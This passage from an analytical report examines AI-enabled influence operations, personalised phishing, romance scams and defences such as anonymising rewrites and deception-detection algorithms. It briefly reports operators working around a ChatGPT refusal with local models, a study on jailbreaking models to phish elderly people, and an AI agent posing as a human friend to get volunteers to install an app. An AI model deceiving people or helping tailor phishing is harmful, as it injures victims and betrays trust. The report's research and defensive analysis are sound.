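CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a leak of more than 2,700 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor. In five months of 2022, the agency's staff recorded posting 14,606 comments, nearly 100 a day, under articles on 21 British news outlets, from the BBC to Wales Online. They had prepared sequences of comments that could make it look as if readers were arguing with one another. They also ran fake opinion polls to show divisive claims to people who might have ignored them elsewhere.

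The agency studied its audience as a population. It held focus groups in Kazakhstan to find public worries it could exploit. Once the agency knows that many people share a grievance, it can write one comment for thousands of readers without knowing anything about any individual reader.

Later operations that used AI followed much the same pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, names a Russian operation "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark ran a false research body in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under an invented leader called Mia Clark. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Its local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and they produced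 most of its material themselves. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had exposed accounts promoting another such front, the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

Dark Clark mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador supposedly insulted Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia, the group released another fake recording, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

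The operators also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one such event took place, that a Polish outlet covered it, and that a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. The operation exploited an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians, which the operators could have learned about from a history book. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and fakes made with AI were a minor part of their work.

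AI was more useful to the Iranian operation. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 of them, though the articles often drew few comments. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. The operation mainly needed to convince editors, and sometimes it could bypass them. One of the fake journalists, for example, posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where staff do not review posts before publication.

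OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads. A campaign that reaches the mainstream press scores at least 4. The table gives OpenAI's ratings for the two October cases and three from its February report.

| Operation | Main uses of AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia, aimed at Latin America) | Internal reports, some fake material | 5 |
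| Bogus Bylines (Iran, aimed at several countries) | Articles, pitches to outlets, comments | 4 |
| No Bell (probably Russia, aimed at Africa) | Articles, many under the name of an apparently fictitious academic | Low 4 |
| Trolling Stone (several countries, defending an alleged cult leader held in Argentina) | Articles and comments | Low 4 |
| Fish Food (probably Russia, aimed at several countries) | Social media posts and comments | High 3 |

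These accounts describe bulk production, false identities and placement in the press, but not profiles of individual readers. Fish Food offers a rough test of whether the text mattered. One of its operators generated seven posts with a single prompt, and different X accounts published six of them. The most successful post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. An operator's existing audience therefore probably matters far more than the wording.

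Even a rating of 5 does not show that anyone changed their mind. Official denials contributed to Dark Clark's rating, but a prompt denial may also have stopped people from believing the lie. DiResta (2026), who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question. Some of the uses of AI she mentions are office work. For example, Iranian propagandists had Claude draft the doctrine for their campaigns and help plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

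Many campaigns reach few people. The same Chinese user who reported on dissidents described a campaign attacking Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, over immigration, the cost of living and American tariffs. OpenAI found matching YouTube videos, none with more than four views. In another update, the user counted over 50,000 posts by one unit on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received more than 300 shares or comments.

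Covert American campaigns have also struggled to attract engagement. In 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, studied fake accounts that had promoted American interests over five years, mostly in the Middle East and Central Asia. Most of the accounts' posts received no more than a handful of likes or shares.

Modelling an individual may still be worthwhile if that person has a large audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to keep criticising the United States. The operators only had to understand what would please the influencer, who then reached the public for them.

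### China's interest in personalisation

The strongest evidence that a state wants to model ordinary people concerns China. Hanhijärvi (2026) compares China and Russia in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, written for Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre that helps European and NATO countries counter covert threats. Russian groups rely on AI tools available on the open market and have little money to build their own, whereas Chinese groups can use advanced domestic models and large collections of user data. Since at least 2018, Chinese military researchers have wanted software that would analyse people's reactions online and respond in real time. Hanhijärvi finds that Chinese actors have increasingly moved from flooding platforms with favourable content towards using algorithms to influence individual users.

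Most of the operations she describes are less personal than this. They include AI-generated newsreaders, memes about Taiwanese politicians, invented American voters, and content adapted to local audiences or age groups. The evidence for individual targeting is mainly Chinese strategy papers and the technical capacity to do it. Better technology also hasn't clearly produced better results, since the operation OpenAI rated highest was Russian and relied heavily on local staff.

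GoLaxy, a Chinese company, may have gone further. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) describes leaked company documents suggesting that it uses generative AI in influence campaigns aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) also treat the leak as revealing Chinese operations in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on technology and law. The *New York Times* reported in August 2025 that GoLaxy had collected data on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents describe artificial personas that would adapt to the people they talked to.

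If GoLaxy has a working product of this kind, it is the closest known example of the misuse described in the argument. But the company denied the reports, and nobody has published evidence that it used the system on Americans. A file on a member of Congress could be little more than a list of votes and speeches about China, which lobbyists routinely keep. The leak is good evidence that somebody wanted to build such a system, but much weaker evidence that it persuades anyone.

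In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects political actors to succeed mainly by generating large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, without relying on psychological profiles. The results of the persuasion experiments fit this view, and a government that read them might reasonably spend its money on producing more content.

### Countering an adversary's operations

A good model of the people who run these campaigns would help defenders work out who is behind an operation, what it will target next and how it will react to exposure. Only the first use is well documented. OpenAI inferred that Nimbus Hub's supposed Hong Kong staff were in mainland China because they wrote in the simplified characters used there and worked mainland office hours. This is "keyhole" recognition, since the users presumably did not realise how much they were revealing.

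Operators adapt once they learn what investigators look for. The people behind No Bell and Trolling Stone removed long dashes, which many readers regard as a sign of AI writing, and left a garbled sentence on one Ghanaian news site as a result. Other habits are harder to drop. Linvill thinks Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT for their reports to save work, as many office workers do, and that this helped to get them caught.

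The US government has reduced its efforts to expose foreign influence campaigns, according to Axios. Some American strategists are also interested in offensive information operations. *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers how AI agents could serve the United States in such operations. It praises the Roman emperor Augustus for his ability to time and target his messages. The commentary is a proposal from outside the government and does not establish that the United States has such agents.

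Research funding is similarly hard to interpret. Australia's Department of Defence and its Office of National Intelligence funded Aitchison and colleagues' work on Bayesian belief manipulation. The funding shows that both thought machine deception was worth understanding, but their reason could have been purely defensive, since Australian forces may one day face drones or programs that disguise their purpose.

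It does not show that Australia uses the method on people. The researchers published their work openly, so it is unlikely to be a secret weapon, and a program that learned to move soldiers around a map cannot hold a conversation. But even if the motive was defensive, anyone could later use the idea differently, including governments that did not fund the research.

### Gaps in the public evidence

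Published cases could make bulk content look like the main activity even if it isn't, because mass campaigns have to be visible to work, while a recruiter's email may have only one reader. As an invented example, suppose investigators find half of all mass campaigns but only one in twenty private approaches. If they know of ten campaigns and two approaches, the true numbers would be about 20 and 40. In an earlier investigation of a supposed news outlet called Focus Lens News, OpenAI rated the public posts at the low end of category 2 but had too little evidence to judge the effect of the operation's social engineering.

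AI companies also see only what happens on their own services. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports mentioned running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on the operators' own systems, and listed profiling among the uses of AI. American companies may therefore see very little of a Chinese operation's profiling, even when they see a good deal of its paperwork.

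Companies often cannot tell what a request is for, even on their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that many requests, such as translating a text or building a website, could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Published cases also do not show how common misuse is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents the most notable and novel cases and says that they are not typical.

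Much of the remaining evidence comes from people with a reason to boast. Dark Clark's operators took credit in their reports for events they had not caused. A user linked to Rybar, the Russian propaganda network behind Fish Food, drafted plans for interference in Africa with annual budgets of up to $600,000, but OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground. Cambridge Analytica and GoLaxy had services to sell. AI companies also benefit from reporting misuse they stopped, because it advertises their vigilance.

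A leaked file is better evidence that a government collects profiles than that the profiles change anyone's mind. Secrecy hides what people have tried, and when they boast to clients and superiors, they mostly exaggerate their results.

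## Harms to individuals and to public discussion

Hardly any of the state operations in the last section had a measurable effect on opinion. Fraud is easier to study, because victims can count their losses and researchers can count how many people click on a link. The first half of premise 6 is that modelling people does serious harm. The evidence is good for fraud, thinner for blackmail, and mostly indirect for damage to public discussion.

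### Six attacks on a person's agency

Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, classifies harms by imagining an adversary who wants to reduce someone's agency, meaning their ability to choose their own goals and make effective plans. The table gives an example of each of the six ways the adversary could do this. The last column gives a judgement of how much knowing the individual would help the adversary, which is not part of Swarup's scheme.

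| Attack | Example | Value of a personal model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the person's actions from succeeding | A fake investment site blocks a withdrawal | None |
| Spoil their planning | A fake law firm charges a fraud victim to recover the lost money | Some |
| Shape their desires and goals | A false girlfriend makes a lonely man want a future with her | High |
| Make their goals seem unachievable | Fake accounts convince a resident that nobody would sign her petition | Some |
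| Damage their ability to form true beliefs | A politician dismisses a genuine recording as an AI fake | None |
| Leave them only bad options | A blackmailer offers a choice between paying and exposure | High |

Swarup gives no data on how common these attacks are, but the scheme helps explain why some frauds last so long. He argues that people who cannot detect an attack on their agency keep making new plans as each one fails. Investment fraudsters rely on this when they charge a victim one invented tax after another to release money that is already gone.

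### Money lost to fraud

The persuasion experiments did not settle whether personal details help more in fraud than in politics. Research on phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone to get them to click a harmful link or reveal a password, suggests that they do.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. For some recipients, software searched the web for their email address, and language models turned the results into a profile and a tailored email, at a cost of about $0.03 per email. Of the people who received tailored emails, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.9% of those who received a generic email.

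That comparison exaggerates the benefit of personalisation. Everyone who received a tailored email had some public information online, while most of the generic emails apparently went to people who had none and rarely clicked on anything. The table compares people with similar amounts of public information.

| Public information about the recipient | Generic AI email | Tailored AI email |
|---|---|---|
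| Low | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Medium | 7.2% | 12.1% |
| High | 5.6% | 6.3% |

On this comparison, tailoring multiplied clicks by about 1.7 in the first two groups and barely helped in the third. The ratios are rough because few people with profiles received generic emails. Even so, the relative gain in the first two groups is much larger than the one-twentieth that personalisation added in the 19-model study of political persuasion.

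Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) found in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* that about ten public posts were enough to tailor an email, and that the emails typically used only one or two real details about the person. Richer profiles did not help, because the models tended to paraphrase them and stray from their details, which made the emails vaguer. A rough model of the target seems to be enough, as with the *ToMAP* persuader.

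People still wrote better emails than the program did. Czybik and colleagues wrote emails by hand for 100 recipients, and 24 clicked, but the writing took nearly 12 hours. The program used small models that ran on the researchers' own hardware, and stronger models may already write emails as well as people do. In a smaller experiment with 101 people, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), 54% of those who received fully automated tailored emails clicked, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% of a control group.

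Older people are a worry because Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. That is 4.5% per email, close to the rate for generic emails at the university. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

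The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public, puts total losses in 2025 at $20.9 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or about 4%, of which $632 million was investment fraud and $19 million romance fraud. The real share is probably higher, because many victims do not realise that a scammer used AI. However, the category includes cloned voices and fake celebrity videos, so it does not show how much of the money depended on a model of the victim. The FBI did not record the category in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine.

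Estimates of how much AI increases criminals' profits differ widely. INTERPOL (2026) estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, while Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

### How romance scammers use a model of the victim

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim towards a fake investment site. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them survivors of human trafficking. One said they had to find out each target's age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The scam team then decided whether to continue. Scammers used this model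 of the target partly to rule out people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts.

All 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. To test whether AI could maintain a friendship with a target by itself, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat for a week with a human and an AI agent, both presented as human. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners persuaded 18%, a difference of about six people.

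The comparison is not entirely fair, because the human partners had only six hours of training and recommended a different app than the AI did. The trial also doesn't show how much modelling contributed, since both kinds of partner could learn about the volunteer as they talked. But it shows that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week and use it to get something.

The scams also harm many of the people who send the messages. Criminal gangs hold them in guarded compounds and threaten them with violence if they miss their quotas. Automation could eventually reduce the demand for forced labour, but according to the insiders, trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

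### Secrets and threats

A blackmailer could use software to identify the owner of a pseudonymous account, or to guess that the owner is gay or in debt, and then threaten to reveal it. A wrong guess would do the blackmailer little harm, because the recipient would probably ignore the message.

Documented blackmail mostly does not rely on inferring secrets from what people write. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images. The criminals usually had, or claimed to have, images that victims had sent to someone they trusted. People in their twenties made the most reports, and those over 60 lost the most money. Losses in extortion complaints that mentioned AI came to $2.9 million, compared with $122 million for all extortion.

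Financial losses understate this harm. Shame and fear often stop victims from seeking help, and a victim who sends more images instead of money may report no financial loss. Still, the evidence that software can infer secrets is much stronger than the evidence that blackmailers use it this way.

### Decisions based on planted evidence

Investment scammers often let a victim withdraw a small sum early on. This works because the victim takes the payment as evidence that the site is honest. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the site is honest, and that an honest site would pay out 95% of the time and a fraudulent one only 10%. After a successful withdrawal, her confidence should rise to 80%. But if fraudulent sites actually make such payments 80% of the time, it should rise only to 34%.

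She has reasoned correctly from a wrong assumption about fraudsters. The scammer has a better model of her than she has of the scammer, which is the situation Manheim warned about. The scammer's model can be quite general, though, because most people would make the same assumption.

Beliefs about health or politics can also lead to bad decisions, but the damage is harder to trace. The persuasion experiments measured changes in opinion and small donations, and did not track whether people later made choices they regretted.

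### Learning that a friend was a machine

After Gressel and colleagues told the volunteers that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Nearly all of those who had been suspicious during the week had convinced themselves they were wrong. One participant then said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Another had found the conversations almost addictive.

The researchers recorded no serious distress, but the friendships lasted only a week and nobody lost money. A person who has confided in a program for a year could react much more strongly. Victims of romance scams suffer lasting distress when the person they trusted turns out to be a criminal. It is unclear whether they would feel worse if they learned they had been talking to a program.

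### False majorities and silence

A false majority can do harm without changing anyone's opinion, because people who feel outnumbered often keep quiet. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) surveyed Reddit users and found that 72.1% of those who believed they held a minority view stayed silent. Users who believed they were in the minority were half as likely to post as those who thought most others agreed with them.

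Suppose a town is evenly split over a new road, and fake accounts convince the road's supporters that they are outnumbered. If supporters then post half as often as opponents, the genuine comments will run two to one against the road. The fake accounts could then stop posting, because real residents' comments would sustain the false impression. This assumes that feeling outnumbered causes people to post less, which a survey cannot prove, because people who post less may be quicker to assume that others disagree with them.

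Simple automated nudges seem to have little effect. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards from either an apparently human account or an openly labelled bot. None of the awards made people post more than a control group. People told by the bot that they had won its lottery posted slightly less, but the researchers made so many comparisons that this could be chance. They warn that users may be less resilient to bots that imitate human conversation.

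Dissidents and journalists face more direct pressure. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of thousands of personas to send them tailored abuse and adapt to each reply. They fear that targets will withdraw from public life before anyone can establish that the abuse was organised. Reports of Chinese operations against critics abroad confirm that states want to do this, but do not show how often it succeeds. Success would be hard to measure because that would require counting the articles that targets decided not to write.

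### Suspicion and exaggerated warnings

People who know that fake accounts exist may start to distrust real ones. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing assistant for online mental health support, participants worried that people seeking help would wonder whether anyone had really read their posts. Better AI writing would not solve this, because the doubt extends to comments written without AI. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) describes a similar problem on question-and-answer sites. Most survey respondents thought they could recognise AI writing, but interviewees often struggled to.

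Exaggerated warnings could make this worse. In the earlier example of complaints about a hidden leak, a reader who has heard that most such complaints are fake may give six complaints from six real neighbours no more weight than one. The water company could then avoid responsibility for the leak.

Dishonest people can exploit the same doubts. Swarup discusses the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician or company gains by dismissing real evidence as AI-generated. Schroeder and colleagues add that some manipulators may welcome being exposed because it spreads confusion. They also note that people may discredit genuine opponents by calling them bots.

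None of these works measures how much warnings reduce trust, and some extra scepticism is healthy. But the risk of losing trust is a good reason to be careful with striking figures, such as the 81.2% from the debate trial, which is easy to misread.

### What one percentage point could do

Small effects might matter if they reach enough people. Suppose 10 million people vote and candidate A is on course to win by 5,050,000 to 4,950,000. If just over 50,000 voters, about 0.5% of the total, switch from A to B, B wins instead.

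Multiplying a shift of 1%, about the size of the uncertain estimate from the eight-week experiment, by the whole electorate assumes that the manipulator reaches everybody, that everybody is open to persuasion, that the effect lasts and that nobody pushes back. With less generous assumptions, the 100,000 shrinks quickly:

- If only one voter in ten is open to persuasion, 10,000 switch.
- If the campaign reaches 5% of those voters, 500 switch.
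- If 15% of the effect survives until polling day, 75 switch.
- If the other side runs an equally effective campaign, the net change is zero.

The first two figures are invented. The third is roughly the share of the AI systems' effect that remained after five to ten months in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so a campaign in the final week would keep more of its effect.

A stronger method would change the result, but the campaign would still have to reach enough voters. If open conversations moved persuadable voters by 21 percentage points, as they did on basic income, and none of the effect faded, the campaign would still need to hold conversations with nearly a quarter of the million persuadable voters to change the winner. Russia's Internet Research Agency had nowhere near that reach on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which 1% of users saw 70% of its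 content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could overcome the limits of an operation run by people. AI makes content cheaper to produce, but the campaign would still need people to read it.

The scale argument is therefore correct that a tiny effect could decide a very close vote, but it is a weak reason to expect that this will happen. It is more convincing for local votes, where a few dozen people can change the result and one operator could plausibly talk to most of them.

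### A few people or a whole population

*Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia et al., 2025) distinguishes campaigns that shape public opinion from those that try to obtain private information from people in governments, companies and banks. A model of the individual target matters much more for the second kind, and the phishing results can be used to estimate how much more.

An attacker who wants to get into an organisation may need only one person to click. The estimates here use the click rates for people with little public information and assume that each person decides independently. If only five employees have the access the attacker wants, the chance that at least one clicks is 33% with generic emails and 49% with tailored ones, rising to 75% at the rate Czybik and colleagues achieved by hand. If any of a hundred employees would do, even generic emails are almost certain to succeed,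 and modelling each person adds almost nothing.

Harms to individuals and to public discussion can be connected. Musulan and colleagues note that phishing attacks on John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, exposed private information and caused a major controversy. The attackers had to deceive only one man to obtain information that news coverage then spread to millions of voters.

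## Making people harder to profile and manipulation easier to detect

The second half of premise 6 is that defences do not remove the harm. Some defences need no new law or company policy: people can reveal less about themselves, learn to recognise manipulation, or use software that flags suspicious accounts and messages. Rewriting posts to hide personal details has the best evidence, and can more than halve the share of personal traits that a language model guesses correctly. However, it hides a person's home town much better than their worries and opinions. Detection software either misses most manipulation or risks wrongly flagging many honest people.

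### Hiding and deleting old posts

In June 2025 Reddit began letting users hide their posting history from their profiles. This would have hampered the Zurich researchers, whose profiling model read each poster's last 100 posts and comments. But according to heise's *Reddit users can now hide posts and comments in their profile*, hidden posts still appear under the username in each community, so a patient searcher can reconstruct the history.

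The option also protects manipulators. PPC Land's *reddit profile privacy feature enables bot farms to conceal spam operations* describes moderators' complaints that operators of fake accounts use it to avoid detection. One moderator wanted Reddit to restrict it to accounts at least a year old, which would presumably raise costs for operators who buy accounts in bulk. Moderators can still see a user's full history for 28 days after the user posts or comments in their community, according to Social Media Today, but ordinary readers who want to check a stranger cannot.

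Platforms can also make it harder to collect posts in bulk. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast programs can request user data, detecting automated collection and restricting large exports. These measures would slow someone profiling a whole forum, but not someone interested in one person. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that language models with web access can open public accounts and analyse them directly. In the experiments described earlier, about ten public posts were enough to tailor a phishing email.

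Deleting posts helps because software links accounts more easily when they share more details. But deletion does not remove copies, and large collections of old Reddit comments are publicly available.

Starting again under a new name offers limited protection too. Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later profile, with a year's gap between them, and searched for each user's later profile among 10,000 candidates. Their program linked about a third of the users when its threshold was set so that 99% of its matches were correct. These people had not been trying to hide, so someone careful would be harder to link, but they would have to avoid their favourite subjects, which are probably why they joined the forum.

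### Rewriting posts with a language model

Software that removes only names and places leaves in clues such as the mention of a hook turn. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed rewriting the text with two language models. One infers the writer's traits and lists the clues it used, and the other rewrites the passages that contain those clues. The models repeat this until the first can no longer infer the traits or they reach a set number of rounds.

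The researchers tested the method on 426 real Reddit profiles, using GPT-4 both to guess personal traits and to rewrite the text. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled traits correctly before rewriting and 41.6% after five rounds. Microsoft's Azure tool, which blanks out the names, places and other details it recognises, reduced the figure only to 66.3%. When the model rewrote the text without being given the guesses, it did about 10 points worse.

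Rewriting was best at hiding precise details. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 could identify the writer's city in only 1.3% of cases, but it still got the country right in 46%. Some of the remaining inferences relied on stereotypes. If a writer discusses shades of lipstick, a model will guess that the writer is a woman even after every direct reference to sex has been removed.

Using GPT-4 to rewrite private text means sharing the original with an AI company. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do the rewriting on the user's own computer. The table shows how many traits a stronger model could still infer, and that model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the text kept its meaning. The comments were synthetic, and the harder ones revealed traits through context.

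| Method | Traits inferred, ordinary comments | Meaning | Traits inferred, harder comments | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 62% | 1.00 | 78% | 1.00 |
| Azure | 61% | 0.94 | 73% | 0.90 |
| Rewriting by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.76 | 45% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 0.61 | 38% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 20% | 0.42 | 33% | 0.36 |

The most private version of GRASP hid about two-thirds of what the model could infer from ordinary comments, but it also cut the text's meaning score by more than half. People can't leave out a personal detail, such as a divorce, when they want advice about it.

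People find this kind of rewriting hard to do themselves. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, told 240 Americans which trait a model could infer from a short text and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. They succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT given the same simple instruction. Most people paraphrased, which worked least often. One participant, trying to hide a taxi driver's job, changed "driving them around" to giving people "rides". Replacing a detail with something more general, such as changing "MBA" to "my degree", worked better.

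### Hiding from a program that can search the web

Keeping someone anonymous is harder when an attacker can search the web, because an unusual project or career change may be enough to identify the person. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) collected 53 real interview transcripts whose speakers an AI agent had apparently identified. Their program, AURA, first uses a model with web search to find details that could identify the speaker. It then masks those passages, writes several replacements and chooses among them, giving priority to privacy.

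The researchers tested each method against three AI agents that searched the web. The last column shows how much of the information useful to a researcher remained.

| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and similar identifiers | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA, with the details to hide chosen for each transcript | 0 to 7 | 69% to 76% |
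| Replacing words at random, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA protected privacy better than the older method, mostly because it looked for revealing details beyond standard ones such as age and occupation. It also kept more information, mostly because it replaced only the masked passages. But the 53 speakers' interviews had already been published, so AURA could have helped them only if someone had run it before publication.

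### How a profiler could respond

A defence that works against one model may fail if the profiler switches to a stronger one, or to one that uses different clues. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained GRASP by rewarding it for making a practice attacker guess wrong, it learned to disguise clues without removing them, and a stronger attacker recovered the information. Penalising GRASP whenever the attacker guessed confidently, right or wrong, worked better. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) reports that another system's rewriting beat simple masking against one attacker, but against a second attacker it did no better on medical texts and worse on court documents.

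Writing style can also reveal who wrote a text. *I Am No One* (2026) describes a program that rewrites text to hide its author's style. On a test with known authors, it cut the F1 score of author-identification software from 66 to 26 out of 100, and the text remained almost as fluent as the original. Hiding style may also make impersonation harder. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), a model was worse at imitating someone's voice when it had seen only anonymised examples of their writing.

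*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) proposes altering a text so that the profiling model guesses wrong or refuses to answer. Relying on refusal is a fragile defence because a profiler can use a model that refuses less often.

The larger problem is that these tools are designed to preserve the writer's meaning, which may matter more to a manipulator than the writer's age. Suppose Ruth, the resident in the earlier flood barrier example, writes that she feels guilty about neglecting her mother. A good rewriting tool could hide her town and job, but it couldn't remove the guilt without removing what she wants to ask the forum about. GRASP covers eight traits, including age, income and marital status, but Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh did not test it on health or political views.

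Rewriting therefore protects Ruth better against someone who wants to find her real name, or her employer's name for a phishing email, than against someone who replies to her post and uses what it says to manipulate her.

### Noticing that something does not fit

A target who cannot work out what a manipulator is planning may still notice that the manipulator is not behaving as expected. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a program called the aleph-IPOMDP. It builds on the IPOMDP, a standard mathematical framework for agents that model one another under uncertainty. In this framework, an agent that reasons about others to a certain depth cannot correctly model anyone who reasons more deeply.

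Their main test is a game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, from nothing to all of it in steps of a tenth. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The receiver considers two possible kinds of sender. A selfish sender starts with low offers but raises them after a rejection, so the receiver gains by rejecting low offers early on. A random sender ignores rejections, so the receiver should accept any offer.

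A deeper-thinking sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a generous offer, which a selfish sender would hardly ever make, and then offers very little. The receiver keeps accepting the low offers because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. The deceiver's true type is not on the receiver's list, which is the weakness of type-based models described in the first section.

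The aleph-IPOMDP adds a test of whether the sender belongs on the list at all:

1. The receiver simulates many games against each type of sender on its list.
2. It checks whether the real offers look typical of that type. One way is to compress the record of offers with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. Repetitive offers compress more than random ones do.
3. It checks whether its own total earnings fall within the range it saw in the simulations.
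4. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check.
5. If no type is left, it concludes that the sender is something it cannot model and switches to a defensive policy. In this game, it stops cooperating for good.

As an example of the earnings check, suppose a receiver accepts all 12 offers. Random offers average 0.5, so the receiver should collect about 6 units, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. A total of 2 would be so unlikely that the receiver should stop believing that the sender is random, even without knowing what the sender is doing.

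In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary receiver let a deceptive sender keep 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected. The new checks cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender knew exactly how the checks worked and kept deceiving by planning around them, but to look random it had to make more varied and more generous offers. In a second game, where one player's gain was the other's loss, a player who was losing 2 points a round to an opponent that reasoned more deeply switched to the safest move and broke even.

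With strict settings, the receiver also stopped cooperating with senders who really were random, and both sides lost money. Some settings more than halved the receiver's earnings against a deceiver, compared with having no checks. The best settings differed between kinds of sender.

People could do something similar by deciding in advance how an honest person would behave and when to leave. Someone using an investment site could decide to stop paying the first time it demands a fee to release her own money, even if she doesn't understand the fraud. This rule would not warn her when scammers allow a small early withdrawal, as they often do, because an honest site would allow it too. Alon and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with deceivers who are generous until a last-minute betrayal. The earnings check can partly deal with this because it also reacts to unexpectedly high earnings,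 much as people are told to distrust returns that look too good.

The defence works partly as a threat, which is weaker online because a manipulator loses little when one target walks away, though the target still keeps her savings. An overactive alarm would also be unpleasant to live with, and Alon and colleagues suggest that something like it may contribute to paranoid thinking. They tested only programs, so it is unknown how well people could follow such a rule.

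### Finding automated and coordinated accounts

Software can look for single accounts that behave like machines, such as by posting all night, or for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. The second approach is more promising now that AI can write like a person, since it does not depend on any one message looking artificial. But unrelated accounts often behave alike by chance when there are many to compare.

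Suppose a forum has 10,000 members and 1,000 discussions, and each member posts in 20 discussions chosen at random. The chance that two particular members share at least six discussions is about one in a million. But the forum has nearly 50 million pairs of members, so about 45 innocent pairs will overlap that much. The true number would be far higher because real members choose discussions that interest them, and two gardeners may post in all the same discussions without having heard of each other.

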